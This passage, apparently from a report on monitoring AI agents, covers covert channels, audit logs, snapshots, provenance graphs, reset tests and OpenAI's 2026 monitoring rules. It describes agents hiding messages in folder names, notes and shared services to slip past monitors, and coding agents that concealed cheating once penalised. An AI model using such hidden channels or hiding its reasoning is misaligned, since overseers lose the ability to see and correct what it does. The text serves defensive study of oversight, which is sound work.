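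On the mathematics problems, the defence reduced the channel's rate from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision point, with a task accuracy of 0.96. Identifying one of 400 invoices would then take more than 100 decisions instead of about five. The result held with four different hand models, but the researchers knew the code in advance. For the trained language models, Krzyzanowski and colleagues report only that the defence caused some errors in the hidden message and slightly reduced task accuracy. Those errors may not be enough to block the message, since a channel with an 11% error rate keeps half its capacity.

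A trusted model could choose which supplier the invoice agent checks first, because almost any order will do. But it couldn't choose which suppliers to report without knowing what was in their invoices. A correct report has to depend on what the agent found, so the monitor has to check the agent's reasons for its choices rather than try to remove that dependence.

### Whether to tolerate slow channels

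Proctor and Neumann argued in 1992 that most organisations should not accept covert channels at all, however slow. They doubted that many security officers cared only about how quickly secrets leaked. Noise and delay postpone a leak but don't prevent it. In one of their examples, a channel delivers one bit every 1,000 seconds with 75% accuracy. A spy would get a first answer to a yes-or-no question in about 17 minutes and could be 99% sure of it after around five hours.

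They did allow that a slow channel may be acceptable if the information will no longer be secret by the time it gets out, or if the owner can put a price on the loss. They also argued that an attacker may still be able to use a channel that developers find too difficult to remove. Their solution was an architecture in which each processor handles data at only one security level, and only devices such as disk drives and network units serve several.

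Moskowitz and Kang replied two years later that many practical systems could never remove every covert channel, because they also had to be reliable and fast. In their example, a low-level payroll program sends a high-level program a request to calculate an employee's weekly pay. The low-level program should wait for confirmation that the calculation is complete before it resets the hours worked, but the high-level program could send it information by varying the time of that confirmation. One proposed design avoids this by sending an empty reply immediately and keeping old copies of the hours. However, the payroll program then has no way to check whether its request arrived, and the system must eventually delete old copies, so the hours may be gone when the high-level program needs them.

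Gligor takes a position between the two and says the acceptable rate depends on what the system holds. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 satellite images in an hour, less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could reveal a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key is valid for eight hours, a limit of 0.002 bits per second would be more appropriate.

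Proctor and Neumann have the better argument about slow channels when it comes to overnight memory, since a single bit can be enough and the agent has all night to receive it. But complete separation would prevent the agent from continuing its work. The operator can instead remove the paths that the monitor doesn't record and keep one that it does, such as a notes file that the harness copies to the monitor before each session.

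### Auditing what stays open

Auditing does not interfere with the agent's work. The company could keep folders A and B, the chart and the comments in the accounting system, as long as it recorded their use and someone checked the records.

In classical auditing, users avoid a channel because they know administrators will detect its use. Gligor says this requires an audit that users can't bypass and that doesn't mistake ordinary activity for a leak. Both requirements are hard to meet. One operation may serve several channels and also have innocent uses, and the audit logs of the time didn't record which hidden variable it had changed. Even with a good log, administrators can't read an encrypted message or, in general, tell a message from noise unless the signal is a constant stream of zeros or ones.

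The Orange Book also required only that systems be able to audit these channels, not that administrators actually audit them, which weakened the deterrent. Similarly, in its July evaluations, OpenAI recorded the agents' reasoning but had no monitor reading it.

It is doubtful that audits would deter agents. An employee who leaks data may lose their job, but an agent's session will be over before anyone reviews it. Developers could penalise a model in training whenever an audit found hidden notes, but the model might learn to hide them better. When OpenAI penalised its coding agents for reasoning about cheating, they stopped revealing their cheating.

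An audit is more useful if it leads to a quick response. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

The invoice company has more time than that. Delay doesn't limit the folders, because of the overnight gap, but an auditor has several hours to examine them before the agent can read them in Tuesday's session. If the auditor works out what B means and agrees that those suppliers need another look, the folders can stay. Otherwise the operator can restore the original names before the session starts, and the agent must check those invoices again.

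## What sandbox monitoring has to cover

An overnight review protects the company only if the auditor knows what to review. Folders A and B are easy to find, but Monday's session may also have left a running interpreter, a cached package and a comment in the accounting system. For each place where information can survive, the auditor has one question for each step in the definition of external memory:

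- Write: who or what changed it, when, and what did the change contain?
- Persist: what was there when the run ended, and what was still there when the next one began?
- Read: which later session or program took it in, and what exactly did it receive?

An auditor needs records of both reads and writes to tell whether an agent is using its environment as memory. Without the read records, the auditor can't distinguish files that a later session used from files that no later session used. If Tuesday's session did read a file, the auditor needs the write records to tell whether Monday's session left it or it was, for example, an invoice that an employee added overnight.

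### The coverage specification

The auditor first needs an inventory. A resource matrix like the one for the invoice sandbox is a good start, but it lists only what the agent's tools and scripts can reach. The software around the agent may also load files into the context on its own. Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches an agent framework's source code for such files. In three frameworks, it found 31 that the agent could write to and that later entered the model's context. Such files include long-term memory, daily notes, cached summaries and lists of scheduled tasks.

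The monitor then needs the following records for each kind of resource.

| Resource | Write | Persist | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | The process that made each change | A copy of every changed file | The process that opened the file, and the text that reached the model |
| Names, folders, dates and order | Every creation, move and deletion | A full listing, including temporary files | Each listing as the agent received it, in the same order |
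| Images | The program and data that produced the image | The saved file | The image as the model received it, after any resizing |
| Interpreters and other running programs | The commands sent to them | A list of what is running, with a copy of its memory | The output of later commands, and any files they change |
| Caches | The request that added each entry | A list of entries | Responses that came from the cache, and how long they took |
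| Summaries and memory kept by the harness | The text the harness saved | The saved text | The context that included it |
| Shared services outside the sandbox | The session behind each change | An export of the records, including deleted ones | The session behind each query, and the reply |

Reading a file usually leaves little or no mark on it. If nobody logs the read at the time, inspecting the disk later probably won't reveal that it happened.

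For shared services, each session needs its own login. Otherwise the records won't show who wrote what, as in the 2026 case.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends append-only storage that only the agent's runtime can write to. The cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

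A log that is protected from later edits can still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The harness used a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, so that later edits can be detected. All 28 records passed the chain's check because nobody had edited them after they were written.

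The proposed remedy is a second set of records that the harness doesn't write. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process that starts, and every file that changes. A program then compares these records with the harness's own, looking for missing and invented entries. The program caught all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, with rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

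The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted, which was that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues tested runs of at most seven minutes, so it is less clear how well the method handles work that lasts for days. They checked harnesses rather than agents, but an agent that can edit its harness's log could falsify the record in the same ways.

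### Snapshots before and after a run

A snapshot is a copy of the sandbox's state at one moment. An auditor can use snapshots like this:

1. Before the session, pause the sandbox and record every file's name, location, dates and hash (a short code computed from its contents).
2. Save the memory of any running programs, and export the records that the agent can reach in outside services.
3. Repeat both steps when the session ends.
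4. List everything that the session added, changed, moved or deleted.
5. Take another snapshot just before the next session, to separate the agent's changes from anything that people or other programs did overnight.

The hashes matter because a file can change without changing size. If the agent corrects "supplier 17" to "supplier 71" in its notes, the file stays the same size. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that tracks its own files, doesn't treat a matching size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

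Comparing snapshots catches changes that the command doesn't mention. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that neither users nor agents could reliably tell what a command would do. They built a file system, YoloFS, that takes a snapshot after each command, shows the agent what changed, and holds the changes until the user approves them. In their tests, YoloFS had a negligible effect on the speed of file operations.

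Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the agent seemed to think the changes fit the task, though the user could still reject them. Hidden memory is more likely to resemble those 3, because an action that creates it, such as sorting invoices into folders, can also fit the task.

A snapshot of the files alone is incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if an operator restores old files but leaves a program running, the program's memory still holds the contents of files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* puts the time for a file-system snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds, and for a snapshot of a small virtual machine at 0.2 to 2 seconds. *Planarian* (2026) saves the running programs and the file system together. But *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that even these broader methods leave out external state, so a comment in the accounting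 system needs a separate export.

Snapshots also miss anything that the agent creates and deletes between them, and they don't show who read what.

### System-level event logs

Programs read and write files through the operating system's kernel, so a logger there can record operations that never appear in the agent's tool calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also captures the messages between the agent and its model, and links a message to later system events by checking which process started which, how close together in time they occurred, and whether the same file or command appears in both.

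Zheng and colleagues found that monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. In a test where a web page tricked the agent into sending out a system file, they reduced 521 events to 37 and gave those to another model, which identified the attack.

Some loggers slow programs down more than this. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested one that works on several operating systems by checking at intervals which programs are running. It increased running times by 62% to 409%. Their test programs mostly handled files and started other programs, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less.

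Checking at intervals also misses short events. The logger caught a program that ran for about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every half second. A script that renames one folder could finish between checks. Wong and Chen warn that a missing event doesn't prove that nothing happened. A missing event can also lead to a false accusation if the logger misses the program responsible and records only another that fits the description.

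### Linking a write to a later read

A provenance graph is a record of where information came from and where it went. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, build one inside the Linux kernel:

1. Mark the agent's process and every process that it starts.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, mark the file.
3. When any process reads a marked file, mark that process too and record the link.
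4. When a process started by the agent ends, link it to the process that started it.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each of two versions on each of two computers, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. An ordinary tracing tool inside the agent's software did not record the later read. The test used a single prepared scenario, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would miss a link in ordinary use.

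Cui and colleagues' method would probably miss the invoice folders, because it tracks reads of a file's contents and Tuesday's session only lists the folders. The graph would show Monday's script moving the invoices but no link to Tuesday, so an auditor would have to add directory listings as another kind of read. The marks also disappear when the computer restarts, which could easily happen overnight. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a graph that the operator saves and reloads. In its example, an agent stores a confidential forecast in one session and uses it in a report three days later.

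A link in the graph shows only that information could have passed from the write to the read. It does not suggest misconduct. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that harmless use of memory produces the same pattern as an attack.

### Reviewing sessions and agents together

Once the records link sessions to the things they wrote and read, a monitor can review related sessions together:

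1. Give each session an identifier that appears in every log, including those of outside services.
2. For each file, folder, cache entry or outside record, list the sessions that changed it and the sessions that later read it.
3. Merge the records of those sessions in order of time, along with the stored content.
4. Check whether the later session acted on something that only the earlier one could have known.

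*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) shows the need for this. With its alarm set to allow a modest number of false positives, a standard monitor caught only 20% of attacks that split a harmful task among agents in separate user accounts. It caught essentially all attacks that split the task into a sequence of requests.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) suggests watching the agent that hands out work to the others, because its record contains every request. OpenAI's agents had no such coordinator in July 2026. Grouping them by the service they used would not have narrowed the search much either, since 1,200 agents using one message board form 719,400 pairs. In that case, the monitor should read the board and then look up the agents that acted on important messages.

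*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping several agents' audit trails consistent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates those agents. If the agents have no such layer, the operator of the service they share is the obvious substitute.

### The reset test

To find out whether something in the sandbox affected the agent, an auditor can change it and run the session again. Martin and colleagues' artifactless copy works on the same principle, because it removes information from the surroundings and leaves the agent's design alone. For the invoice agent, the test has five steps:

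1. Restore the sandbox as it was before Tuesday's session, with copies of outside services so that no rerun can make a real payment.
2. Decide what to measure, such as whether the session skips a particular supplier. Include the actions of scripts as well as the model's text.
3. Run the session many times with nothing changed.
4. Run it just as many times with only the suspect resource changed.
5. Compare how often the session skips the supplier.

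The auditor can reset the resource, for example by blanking the notes file, or randomise it by shuffling suppliers between the folders while keeping the number in each the same. It's best to try both, because a blank file may look odd enough to change the agent's behaviour by itself, while shuffled folders look normal but contain wrong information that can mislead the agent.

The results below are invented. Each condition has 40 runs.

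| Condition | Runs that skip the supplier |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 26 |
| Nothing changed, second batch | 24 |
| Suppliers shuffled between folders | 9 |
| Notes file blanked | 25 |
| Suppliers shuffled and notes file blanked | 1 |

The sandbox was identical in the first two rows, so the 5-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that skipped the supplier is random variation. With 40 runs in each batch, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 21 points roughly one time in 20. Shuffling the suppliers reduced the share from 65% to 22.5%, a fall of 42.5 points (95% confidence interval about 23 to 62), so the folders clearly affected whether runs skipped the supplier.

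The notes file and the folders carried the same information, so the agent needed only one of them. This is why the notes seem not to matter when the auditor changes them alone. With the folders shuffled, blanking the notes cuts the number of skips from 9 to 1. The remaining skip could be an accident of the shuffling, which will sometimes put the supplier back in folder B.

An auditor who tests one resource at a time can miss memory that has a backup. Testing every pair among 12 resources would take 66 comparisons of 40 runs each, or 2,640 runs. It usually takes fewer runs to reset everything the agent left behind, check whether its behaviour changes, and then restore one resource at a time to find which ones are enough to bring the original behaviour back.

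Small effects are also easy to miss. Suppose the agent skips the supplier in 60% of unchanged runs. The auditor needs about 20 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 385 per condition to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Some memory may matter only in circumstances that don't arise in the reruns, such as when the supplier sends a new invoice.

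False alarms are possible too. Martin and colleagues use a 5% significance level in their experiments. At that level, an auditor who runs independent tests on 12 resources that have no effect has a 46% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. A second batch of runs would show whether the effect is real.

A positive result in the reset test shows that the agent's behaviour depended on the resource, but not that anything was hidden. The counts could be the same even if folder B were named "check again" and the monitor had a complete listing. To test for hidden memory, the auditor could give a reviewer only the monitor's records from before Tuesday's session and ask them to predict which suppliers the agent will skip. If the reviewer does no better than chance but the reset test shows a strong effect, the records either lack the relevant information or hold it in a form the reviewer can't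 interpret. Neither test shows whether the agent intended to hide anything.

### Reasoning and state monitoring compared

Chain-of-thought monitoring reads what the model writes about its plans. State monitoring records what the agent leaves behind and what later sessions take in.

| What happens | Chain-of-thought monitoring | State monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons that B is for suspicious suppliers | Explains what B means | Shows which suppliers are in B |
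| The agent sorts the invoices without explaining why | Probably misses the reason | Shows the sorting and the later listing |
| A crashed script leaves a temporary file that the next session uses | Catches it only if the agent mentions it | Shows the file and the read |
| The agent plans to leave a note | Can raise an alarm before the agent writes it | Has nothing to record yet |
| The agent uses an outside service that nobody has inventoried | May reveal that the service exists | Misses it |

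The 2026 case suggests that general system monitoring is no substitute for recording the notes agents store. The alerts that led OpenAI to investigate came from monitors of its computer systems, and none of them was about stored notes. By then, agents had been using the notes for weeks. OpenAI learned how agents had come to leave notes during training only by reviewing their reasoning.

State monitoring usually takes more storage than chain-of-thought monitoring. For their comparison, Dai and colleagues needed outside records 1.08 times the size of the harness's own, but stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Wong and Chen's logger produced about 12 megabytes in under seven seconds of heavy file activity, a rate of about 7 gigabytes an hour. Chain-of-thought records take up far less space because they are mostly text the model has already generated,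 but having a model read them costs money.

Review also takes time. Even after merging related ones, Zheng and colleagues had 3,153 events from a team of six programming agents. Routine comparisons of snapshots and logs don't need a language model, and careful reading may not be a good replacement for them. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the model that best distinguished altered records from genuine ones noticed only 49% of the alterations.

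Both methods carry serious privacy risks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and login details, making it a valuable target for thieves. State monitoring also captures the customer's files. The company could keep hashes of the files for a year and full copies for only a few weeks. The hashes would still show that Tuesday's session read the same file that Monday's session wrote, but once the copies were deleted, nobody could find out what the file contained.

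An operator who can afford it should monitor both an agent's reasoning and the information it stores, since the reasoning can explain that information, which can in turn reveal what the reasoning leaves out. If cost or privacy prevents this, the operator should prioritize full state monitoring for stores that several sessions or agents share.

### OpenAI's monitoring rules after July 2026

OpenAI's technical report relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, with additional monitoring of its computer systems:

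- Scope: OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, as well as its own use of coding agents. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.
- Content: the monitors examine available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.
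- Response: OpenAI's two 30-minute targets cover notifying staff and then ruling out a false alarm. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
- Shutdown: OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.
- System monitoring: all research environments get a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and control systems. OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines, decoys that set off an alarm, and automated tests of its controls.

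The first 30 minutes begin when a monitor detects something, so they don't limit how long an undetected note can remain in use. OpenAI also plans to define which events staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. That would cover notes like those of July 2026 if a monitor recognised them. But the plan doesn't mention an inventory of places where information can survive, or a log of which agents read what others had written.

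An operator could plant a decoy note that no legitimate task requires reading in a package repository. If an agent opened the note, that would reveal that agents were looking for messages there.

### Stating coverage honestly

"We monitor everything our agents store" is hard to check. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that a claim about an agent can be audited only if it specifies four things in advance:

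- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding whether it is true

For the invoice agent, the claim might be that whenever a session in March read a stored item, the monitor had recorded that item before the session acted on it. Yue Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A single read of an unrecorded item would contradict the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence from outside the agent's own log that would have revealed any such read. If the company has lost one night's logs and found no violation elsewhere, the verdict is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

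A coverage statement should also list what the operator has inventoried, logged and tested. This invented one is for the invoice agent:

| Resource | Writes logged | Contents kept | Reads logged | Reset test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Folder names and order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spending chart | Yes | Yes | File name only | No |
| Python interpreter | Commands only | No | Output only | No |
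| Package cache | No | Yes | No | No |
| Accounting comments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager's inbox | No | No | No | No |

A single percentage would leave out most of this. The company has complete records and a test for two of the seven resources, or 29%. Measured by storage space, the figure could be above 99%, because the invoices take up most of the disk. A comment needs only a few hundred bytes, but that is enough to record which supplier Tuesday's session should skip.

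The statement should describe how the auditor compiled the inventory and give its date, since the agent may install a database the next day. It should also list the gaps the company has accepted. The manager's inbox belongs in the table even if the company has good reasons never to monitor it.
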